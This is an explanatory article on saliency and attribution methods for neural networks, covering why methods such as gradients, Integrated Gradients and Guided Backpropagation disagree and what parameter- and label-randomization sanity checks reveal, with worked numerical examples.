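# Saliency methods that ignore model parameters, and when disagreement between attributions is error

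## What saliency methods compute and why they disagree

Saliency methods are techniques for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. If a network labels a photograph "dog", a saliency method gives every pixel a score meant to measure how much that pixel mattered to the label. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map over the photograph, called an attribution map or saliency map. The same techniques work on the words of a sentence, the samples of a heart trace or the fields of a loan application. People in medicine, finance and law use them to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and different methods often give different maps for the same prediction of the same network.

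### Layers, logits and the backward pass

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, in a picture the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, sums the products in many different combinations and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. An activation function then bends every sum. The most common one, ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer treats the results in the same way, with weights of its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as one nested formula:

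f(x) = Wᵐ φ( Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ( W¹x + b¹ ) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹ ) + bᵐ

Here x is the input, W and b are the weights and biases of each layer, φ is the activation function and m is the number of layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, so these numbers contain whatever the network has learned. The layers run from input to output, and the later ones separate the classes.

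The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Most saliency methods explain one logit at a time, so from here on f stands for the logit being explained.

Many methods also need the backward pass. A toy network with two inputs, one hidden unit h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and one logit f = 3h shows how it works. At the input (2, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 3, so h = 3 and the logit is 9. The backward pass computes how each input affects the logit, starting with the number 1 at the logit and going back through the layers. The last layer multiplies the 1 by 3. The ReLU passes this 3 back unchanged because its input was positive. The first layer multiplies it by 2 for x₁ and by −1 for x₂, which gives the gradient (6, −3). Raising x₁ by 0.01 therefore raises the logit by 0.06,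 and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03. At the input (1, 4), the sum is −2, so the ReLU outputs zero and also blocks the backward signal, which makes the gradient (0, 0).

### From gradients to maps

The gradient map is this list of numbers, one for each input feature:

Gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures sensitivity, the rate at which the logit changes when feature i changes slightly. Many programs drop the sign, and for colour images a common method keeps the largest absolute value among each pixel's three channels.

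Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the value of the feature itself:

Gradient times inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If f is a weighted sum, gradient times input is exactly the amount that feature i adds to the total. If f is nonlinear, it is an approximation, sometimes a poor one. For example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

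Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the way. The user picks a baseline x′, often an all-zero input (in a picture, usually black), and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

Integrated Gradientsᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals the whole change in the output because the scores of Integrated Gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

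Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the picture), weights each map by its average gradient for the chosen class, and adds them up into a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation runs the backward pass but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and uses a fixed rule to distribute it back layer by layer to the input.

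None of these is the obvious definition of importance, and there may not be one. Wang and colleagues point out that a map has as many unknown scores as the input has features, but only one prediction to fit them to. Infinitely many maps satisfy that constraint, and each method adds its own assumptions to select one.

### How often the maps disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of disagreement between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers also used the interviews to decide what to measure. All but one of the participants thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They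 cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers and used them to compare six methods on eight predictive models and four datasets: records of criminal defendants (COMPAS, seven features each), German credit applications, news sentences and photographs. Four of the methods use gradients: the gradient itself, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, measure how the output changes as parts of the input are removed, without using the network's internals.

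For the neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked features in partly opposite orders. On news sentences, most pairs had the same word at the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

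In a further study, Krishna and colleagues looked at what people do when explanations disagree. They report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. The figure needs some care because it represents just 12 people, out of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Half of the 14 had a personal heuristic, such as a favourite algorithm or the most recent paper, and 36% had no method. Still, only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful to the model.

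On the COMPAS data, gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other, whatever the measure or model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because the true explanation of a complex model is harder to find. Complexity may be part of the reason, but the pattern also held for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function and has nothing hidden for a method to get wrong. Gradient and gradient times input rank the features of such a model differently because the first ranks them by weight and the second by weight times value.

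### A disagreement in which both maps are right

Two saliency maps can rank features differently without either being wrong. For example, let f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, so that the output is 8. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks a first, while gradient times input is (3, 5), which ranks b first. The gradient measures sensitivity, which here is how much the output rises when a feature increases by one unit. Gradient times input measures contribution, which here is how much the output falls when a feature is set to zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives (3, 5), because it equals gradient times input for any weighted sum.

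A single method can also give two different attributions for the same input without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, ½ and ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ doesn't change along the line from the baseline to the input. Each result correctly accounts for the change in output from its own baseline.

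Recent measurements are consistent with this explanation. Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, trained networks to predict children's cognitive test scores from brain scans and then compared three gradient methods. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or higher in all of the best model combinations. The plain gradient had little or slightly negative correlation with both, down to −0.35 with Integrated Gradients. Rahman and colleagues also attribute the difference to the fact that the first two methods scale by the input and the plain gradient does not. They correctly add that the high agreement is no evidence that the two similar methods are faithful, since similar methods would agree even if they shared a fault.

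*Position* (2026), a paper on networks for DNA sequences, draws a stronger conclusion from similar numbers. It compared five methods on the same trained models and found rank correlations consistently below 0.4 between pairs. It assumes that methods which reliably recovered the true explanation would give consistent results. The function 3a + b is a counterexample to this. Low agreement shows that at most one of the maps can be *the* explanation, if there is one, but not that any of them is false.

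The same caution applies to *Beyond Local Inspection*, a heart-trace study by Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), which ran 13 gradient-based methods on four networks that each recognised one heart condition. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, medical guidelines direct doctors to the ST segment, a stretch of low voltage between two tall waves. One form of relevance propagation placed 4.6% of its positive relevance there, while a variant that uses the sign of the input but not its size placed 63.8% there. Gumpfer and colleagues write that one model cannot account for both figures. I think one model can, although they are right that the difference comes from the methods and not the network. For example, in 3a + b with b = 5a, feature b has a quarter of the total under the gradient and five eighths under gradient times input. The study does show that a doctor would get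 a very different impression of the same network depending on the choice of method.

### A map that ignores the weights

Not every map is right in its own terms. Sarpong and Commey come close to saying otherwise when they call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". The question is ill-posed when the choice is between sensitivity and contribution. But suppose somebody computes a map of f = 3a + b by reporting only the size of each feature, which gives (1, 5) when a = 1 and b = 5. If we replace the function with f = 8a, the output at that input is still 8 and the map is still (1, 5), even though the new function doesn't use b.

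| Map | For f = 3a + b | For f = 8a |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (8, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 5) | (8, 0) |
| Size of the input alone | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

The first two maps change with the function, and both show that b no longer matters. The last map stays the same, as it would for any weights, and gives its highest score to a feature that the function ignores. It describes the input accurately but is wrong as an explanation of the prediction, whichever question we ask about the function, because the function was not used to compute it.

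This error is hard to see from the map. For f = 3a + b, the input-only map ranks b above a, as gradient times input does, so checking it against a sound method would show perfect agreement on the ranking. In a picture, a map that only traced the outlines of objects would often look convincing, because the object the network named has outlines. A method can also depend on the weights and still produce maps that resemble the input. Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, but when Gumpfer and colleagues included the raw signal as a control "map", Integrated Gradients had a mean rank correlation of 0.69 with the signal's amplitude, against 0.07 for the plain gradient. They acknowledge that this correlation arises partly by construction for methods that multiply by the input.

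No popular method is as crude as the one in the bottom row of the table. More troubling are methods whose formulas contain the network's weights but whose maps hardly change when an experimenter replaces those weights with random numbers, as Sarpong and Commey report of Guided Backpropagation. Some maps respond to the early layers but barely to the later ones, which distinguish dog from cat. Such a map might misrepresent how the network reached its decision. It might also accurately show something else, such as which parts of the picture the early layers respond to. In that case it is a differently scoped attribution, meaning that it is correct about the network but describes a different aspect of it than another map does. Two conflicting heat maps look much the same in either case, so the problem is to tell which case applies from how a map behaves when the network changes.

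## The randomization tests and what they found

Replacing 3a + b with 8a and checking whether the map changes is a small version of an experiment that works on networks of any size. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment on image networks. They either overwrote a trained network's weights with random numbers or trained a second network on scrambled labels, then compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

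Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so a map that looks the same with trained and random weights cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues note that every method has some invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that leave its maps unchanged. They reject a method only for tasks that depend on what it is invariant to, such as debugging a network, which depends on the weights. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a program that output new random noise on every run would also pass.

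### How the tests work

The cascading version of the parameter randomization test starts at the output and works back towards the input, randomizing one more layer at each step while the layers closer to the input keep their trained parameters. The largest network that Adebayo and colleagues tested this way was Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs and has the right class among its top five predictions for 93.9% of test photographs. Its layers are grouped into blocks with filters of several sizes, so they randomized it block by block, in 17 stages. They replaced the filter weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalization (a step that rescales a layer's outputs). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

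The early stages of the cascade matter most for a method that is supposed to explain a class decision. After the first stage, only the layer that computes the logits is random. The network still detects the features it learned, such as beaks or feathers, but the weights that turned them into class scores have been replaced with random ones, so its predictions are no better than chance. A map that hasn't changed at this point can't depend on the weights that layer had learned.

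Once cascading randomization has reached several layers, we can't tell which of them a saliency map depended on. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others with their trained weights.

In the label randomization test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 may be labeled a 2, and trains a network of the same design with the same procedure. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network gave more than 95% of the training pictures their shuffled labels. Since no rule connects the pictures to the labels, the network can do this only by memorizing, and it does no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test pictures. They give a medical example: if the map for a CT scan stays the same after someone has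 assigned the training diagnoses at random, the map explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

For this test they used small networks and small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the items of clothing in Fashion MNIST. One network had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of unseen MNIST digits correctly. The other was fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and it classified 98.7% correctly. They also ran the parameter randomization test on these networks.

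### How alike two maps are

The tests require a criterion for when two maps count as similar, and much of the later dispute is about this choice. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity.

Two of the measures are rank correlations. They rank the pixels in each map by score and correlate the ranks, which gives 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for the reverse order. A pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks at the bottom if the scores keep their signs, but at the top, alongside pixels that count strongly for the class, if the signs are dropped.

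The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps in small windows. The last measure, histograms of oriented gradients, divides each map into cells, records in a histogram which way the edges in each cell run, and correlates the two sets of histograms. The "gradients" here are changes in brightness across the map, not the gradients computed in the network's backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues applied these two measures only to ImageNet maps because they considered the digit and clothing pictures too artificial.

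To establish what a low score looks like, the researchers compared real maps for 50 photographs with random noise. Every measure was within 0.005 of zero. Two masks of pure noise also scored close to zero, with a maximum of 0.078 on the edge histograms. These scores give a baseline for images with nothing in common, but they don't show how high two maps would score just because they come from the same photograph.

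### What happened to the maps

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed under the cascade, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. One of their measurements conflicts with this result for Grad-CAM, whose SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed the highest, together with those of Guided Backpropagation. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which SSIM can score as similar even when the blobs are in different places. Later critics found further faults in SSIM. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) supports the pass with other measures. It reports a rank correlation of −0.007 between the Grad-CAM maps of a trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and those of a copy with random weights in every convolutional and linear layer.

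Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as failing. They also noticed that, of all the methods they tried, these two produced maps most like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

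Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In both methods' maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The maps also still resembled the originals as measured by rank correlation without signs, SSIM and edge histograms. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps therefore kept the bird's outline, but no longer showed reliably which parts of it counted for or against the class. Anyone who judged the maps by eye, with the signs dropped, could have mistaken the randomized network for the trained one.

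### The correction for Guided Backpropagation

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reported results for Guided Backpropagation that were partly wrong, and a referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, came close to finding this out before publication. The referee thought the description of Guided Backpropagation was incorrect and asked whether the implementation was right. The referee also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps matched the Guided Backpropagation maps pixel for pixel. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. But in one picture, the Guided Grad-CAM map had visible values in the top left corner, where the Grad-CAM map was zero.

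Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later obtained Guided Backpropagation maps that differed from the published ones and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. In their own run on VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed identical when they randomized the last layer.

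Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues have since published an erratum on the code page of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They write that Guided Backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers (those close to the output), but not to all weights. Randomizing the lower layers distorts the map, though it still looks much like the input picture even when the whole network is random.

The paper itself is only partly corrected. The main text of its 2020 version still states that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of model degradation". Its appendix still describes two Guided Backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray, one from a trained network and one from a fully random network, as virtually indistinguishable. That comparison involves random early layers, so it needs the same caution. The results from randomizing one layer at a time need the same caution,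 since the paper describes the maps as almost unchanged whichever layer was random.

Adebayo and colleagues write in the erratum that their overall findings remain unchanged. That is fair for anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another, because the last layers determine that choice and the map doesn't depend on them. But the correction matters because a map that depends on the early layers could still be an attribution with a different scope, whereas one that depended on no weights would be as wrong as the input-only map of 3a + b.

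An earlier workshop paper by the same group contains a formula that fits the corrected result well. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, split the network into lower layers g with weights γ and upper layers f with weights θ, so that the output is

f( g(x; γ); θ )

They then conjectured that the saliency map depends on the lower part alone:

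E(x) ∝ h( g(x; γ) )

Here E is the map and h is the operation specific to each saliency method. The upper weights θ don't appear on the right-hand side, so randomizing them can't change the map, while randomizing γ can. They proposed this as a hypothesis about saliency methods in general. Their later experiments showed that it is false for the plain gradient, but it roughly matches what the erratum describes for Guided Backpropagation.

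### Why the outline stays and the signs don't

Gradient times input keeps the outline of a picture for a reason that has little to do with layers. We can see this in a strip of six pixels, four of them black. Suppose a trained network has gradient A on this strip and a randomized network has gradient B.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
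| Gradient A | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient B | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Input times gradient A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Input times gradient B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 6 |

With signs dropped, the two networks' gradients rank the strip's pixels in almost opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.98. After multiplication by the input, the maps without signs are (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6), which correlate perfectly and show only the picture. With signs kept, the maps correlate at −1, because pixel 5 counts for the class in one network and against it in the other, and the reverse is true of pixel 6. These numbers make the example an extreme case. With many pixels and random gradients, the signs agree about as often as they disagree, so the correlation with signs is near zero.

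*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to the workshop paper by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had made this argument for that method, which also multiplies by the input. The workshop paper had made a stronger claim than the later paper did. It said that random networks produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks, and gave Integrated Gradients on MNIST as one example. Sundararajan and Taly traced the high similarity in that example to the analysis, which had dropped the signs of the attributions and counted the black pixels.

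The baseline was all black, so Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, so maps of the same picture from two different networks will agree on all of those pixels.

It is possible to work out how much correlation this creates. Let p be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, let the other scores be positive and unrelated, and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The zero pixels tie at rank p/2, and the others spread evenly between p and 1, with an average of (1 + p)/2. The gap between the two groups adds p(1 − p)/4 to the variance of the ranks, and both maps share this part completely. The spread among the other pixels adds (1 − p)³/12, and the maps share none of it. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

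correlation = 3p / ( 3p + (1 − p)² )

For p = 0.5 this gives 0.86, consistent with the simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, who found more than 0.8 when half of the entries were zero in both vectors. For p = 0.8 it gives 0.98, so two maps that share only the black background look almost identical by this measure.

Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST digits. When they left out the black pixels and still dropped the signs, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random, then stayed near 0.4. They explained that a random network's map is in effect the picture multiplied by random numbers, so two such maps remain correlated because they share the picture. In a simulation, pairs of such products had an average correlation of 0.424, close to that of the real maps. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs in the MNIST test, the correlation fell to 0. The sum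 of all the scores also shrank towards zero as more layers became random. By completeness, that sum equals the difference between the logit for the picture and the logit for the baseline, so its shrinking showed that the network no longer recognised the digit. Software that rescales every map to the same range of colours hides this change in the sum.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply is convincing on Integrated Gradients, the only method it covers. They say they haven't shown that saliency methods are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper hadn't shown the opposite. Adebayo and colleagues responded in the longer paper by reporting the rank correlation both with and without signs. After that, there is little disagreement about the facts. The signed scores from Integrated Gradients depend on the later layers. However, many programs draw the heat map without signs, and most of what the viewer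 recognises in that map comes from the photograph, whether the network is trained or random. Sundararajan and Taly accept this point about heat maps. They recommend separate colour channels for positive and negative scores, and they agree that visualization needs more work because people look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

Another of the NIPS referees thought the real problem with multiplying by the input was that it treats black as special. On MNIST, black at least means that there is no pen stroke, but in an ordinary photograph there is no reason to treat black differently from grey or white. Even on MNIST, a network could tell a 3 from an 8 by the empty space on the left, and gradient times input would give that space a score of zero. This is correct as a measure of contribution relative to a black picture, but it is not what most people expect when they ask where the network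 looked.

The same problem arises with data other than photographs. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to networks that model weather, used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation in its randomization tests. Each output of these networks depends on a small region, so almost all scores are near zero, and these would raise the rank correlation "in a meaningless way". Both methods did well in the tests when measured by ordinary correlation.

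### With and without the multiplication, in pictures and in text

If the multiplication by the input preserves the outline, removing it should make the outline disappear. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by comparing ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that keeps the averaged gradient but leaves out the factor (x − x′). They ran the cascade on an Inception network, with ten random draws for each layer. From the third step on, the maps without the factor looked like noise, while the maps with it still showed the object. The SSIM between the trained and the randomized maps was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. The factor contains no weights, so the extra similarity can't come from the network.

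The rank correlation computed with signs differed much less between the two versions. For both, it fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. Integrated Gradients therefore still depends on the later layers even with the multiplication, which adds a picture that stays fixed while the signs change.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues then tested text, using BERT, a language network, trained to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and Integrated Gradients gives a score to every number in the list. These scores are hard to interpret individually, so the researchers summed them into one score per word. Randomization changed the maps whether or not the method multiplied by the input, and the median similarity between trained and randomized maps was close to zero for both versions.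 The researchers suggest that this happened because embeddings have no strong visible structure for the multiplication to preserve, and because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization in text than in images. That conclusion needs care because their main measure was SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text. Under rank correlation with signs, the one measure they applied to both, typical similarity fell close to zero in both. Images and text differ in what the reader can see, since the multiplier in a heat map of a photograph is the photograph, which the viewer recognises immediately, while the multiplier in a coloured sentence is an embedding that the reader never sees. They recommend computing the map with and without the multiplication and treating whatever appears only with it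 as a possible trace of the input, which is sound advice for both images and text.

### Maps from shuffled labels

The label randomization test grouped the methods similarly, but with less contrast. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from the gradient and SmoothGrad, its averaged version, differed greatly between the properly trained network and the one that had memorized shuffled labels. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed mainly in their signs, and the shape of the digit remained easy to see. Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirmed the role of multiplying by the input in this test too. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients without that multiplication showed almost no trace of the digit once the labels were shuffled.

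Guided Backpropagation did change visibly in this test, although its map for the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores on most of the digit. The corrected account explains the change, since training on shuffled labels produces different weights in every layer, including the early ones, to which Guided Backpropagation does respond. The label test therefore can't show whether a method ignores the later layers, because a method could pass by responding only to the early ones.

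The reverse inference, from similar maps to a faulty method, also has a gap. One of the NIPS referees pointed out that the features that help a network memorize a picture could be the same ones that help it classify the picture. A network trained to memorize a particular 7 may rely on its strokes, as a network trained on the true labels would. If so, a sound method ought to give similar maps for both networks. The referee still expected some difference and asked for a fuller discussion than the paper ended up with. Similar maps after randomizing the last layer are stronger evidence of a fault, since the experimenter knows exactly which weights changed and that those weights produced the logits.

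### Repeats on other networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to networks that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on three detectors, and examined 15 randomly chosen detections. Besides computing SSIM, they scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the fully randomized detector looked like an edge drawing, or whether its texture had changed. The highest possible total was 7.

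All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest of the three detectors, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the ability to explain a prediction depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

Their own explanation of the EfficientDet-D0 result weakens this conclusion. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two are practically the same method on this detector. The top score is therefore not evidence that Guided Backpropagation works on newer networks. Faster R-CNN scored low because its maps showed a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random, and SSIM rated them as similar because they shared the pattern, even though its centre had moved.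 The researchers' verdicts are also not quite consistent. When discussing the parameter test, they write that all the methods pass, but in their conclusion they write that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass both tests.

They ran the label test on an SSD detector for rubbish on the sea floor, which they trained on wrong class labels and on bounding boxes with random errors. Every method passed. Again, Guided Backpropagation could have passed even if it depends only on the early layers, because training had changed those too.

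*Playing the Network Backward* reports the broadest recent repeat, covering 565 photographs and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network), and ViT-B/16 (a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches). The experiment randomized all convolutional and linear layers but left the normalization layers and part of the transformer's attention mechanism trained. It did not include Guided Backpropagation. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation without signs, then the correlation of the edge histograms.

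| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not reported |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | blank map | 0.25 / 0.86 |

The first three rows agree with the 2018 results. The gradient and Grad-CAM end up near zero, and Integrated Gradients keeps a moderate part of its ranking and edges.

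A preserved outline doesn't prove that a method ignores the network, because the method may assign its scores to regions whose borders come from the picture. LIME's scores can come only from the network's behaviour, since it hides patches of similar colour and records how the output changes. Its edge correlation is still 0.86, far higher than that of any other method in the table, because the patch borders follow the outlines in the photograph whatever the network does. On ResNet-50, the randomized network's output no longer depended on the patches at all, and LIME correctly returned a blank map.

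The result also depends on how much of the network is randomized. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16, the plain gradient map kept a rank correlation of 0.416 with the original. That is well above the 0.01 in the table, even though the gradient method is generally considered to pass. Some similarity is expected while most of the layers are intact, because a gradient contains the weights of all layers multiplied together. A form of relevance propagation stayed at about 1.00 in the same test. The difference between the two methods is clear, but no published threshold separates passing from failing.

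*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* avoids part of this difficulty by using a better baseline, the similarity between maps of different images. For two of its networks, randomizing the final classifying part changed the maps that combine gradients with activations so much that they resembled the originals less than maps of different images resemble each other, so these maps pass the test convincingly.

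LeGrad, a saliency method for transformers, did not pass in that study. Randomizing only the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the LeGrad maps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The maps did change when the cascade continued through the whole network. The erratum describes the same pattern for Guided Backpropagation, an older method tested on a different kind of network. In both cases, the maps depend on the weights, but barely on those closest to the output.

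## Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats negative numbers at each ReLU. It discards values that count against the output. In a network with many units, those values carry much of the difference between one class and another, so what remains is roughly the input image. Sarpong and Commey list this modified rule as the reason the method fails the randomization tests.

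### Three rules for the same ReLU

Suppose that a ReLU received the number y in the forward pass, and that the number R reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. Three methods pass different numbers to the layer below:

Gradient: R if y > 0, otherwise 0

DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation: R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

| Forward input y | Backward signal R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
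|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In convolutional and fully connected layers, all three methods multiply by the same weights. Only the first rule computes a true derivative, so only its map measures sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this rule to make a saliency map for a given image and class.

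In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet for a different purpose, to see which pattern in a photograph had excited a particular unit in the middle of a network. They kept that unit's activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and worked back to the pixels. To undo max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, they recorded the position of each maximum during the forward pass and called these records switches. The network's own feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so they removed negative values to make each reconstructed feature map valid. They did not do this to measure how strongly a pixel affects an output.

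Zeiler and Fergus tested their DeconvNet pictures by sliding a grey square over photographs. Activity in the feature map dropped strongly when the square covered the region shown in the picture, which is good evidence that DeconvNet can locate what activates a feature map. The experiment also showed that this can differ from what drives the class decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

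Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, after building a network without max-pooling. Such a network has no switches, and DeconvNet produced no recognizable structure for its higher layers. They therefore added the gradient's condition to DeconvNet's, so that a signal passes only if the ReLU was active and the signal is positive. They blocked negative signals because these come from units that lower the activation being visualized. The new pictures were sharper, with or without switches, and they compared the methods by sharpness.

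### Two classes with nearly the same map

A small network with two inputs and three hidden units shows what the extra condition removes. The hidden units have input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At the input (3, 2), they output 3, 2 and 5, so all three are active. The output weights are (1, −2, 1) for class A and (−2, 1, 1) for class B, which gives logits of 4 and 1.

To compute the gradient for class A, we multiply each unit's input weights by its output weight and add the results:

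1·(1, 0) − 2·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (2, −1)

Guided Backpropagation sets the −2 to zero at the second unit's ReLU:

1·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (2, 1)

The last column of the next table gives the cosine of the angle between the two classes' maps. The cosine is 1 when the maps point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Map | Class A | Class B | Cosine between classes |
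|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −0.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | +0.8 |

The gradients for the two classes point in nearly opposite directions, as they should, because the input that raises each class's logit lowers the other's. The Guided Backpropagation maps point in similar directions, and each map gives one input the wrong sign. For example, raising the second input by 0.1 lowers the logit for class A by 0.1, but the map for class A gives that input a positive score.

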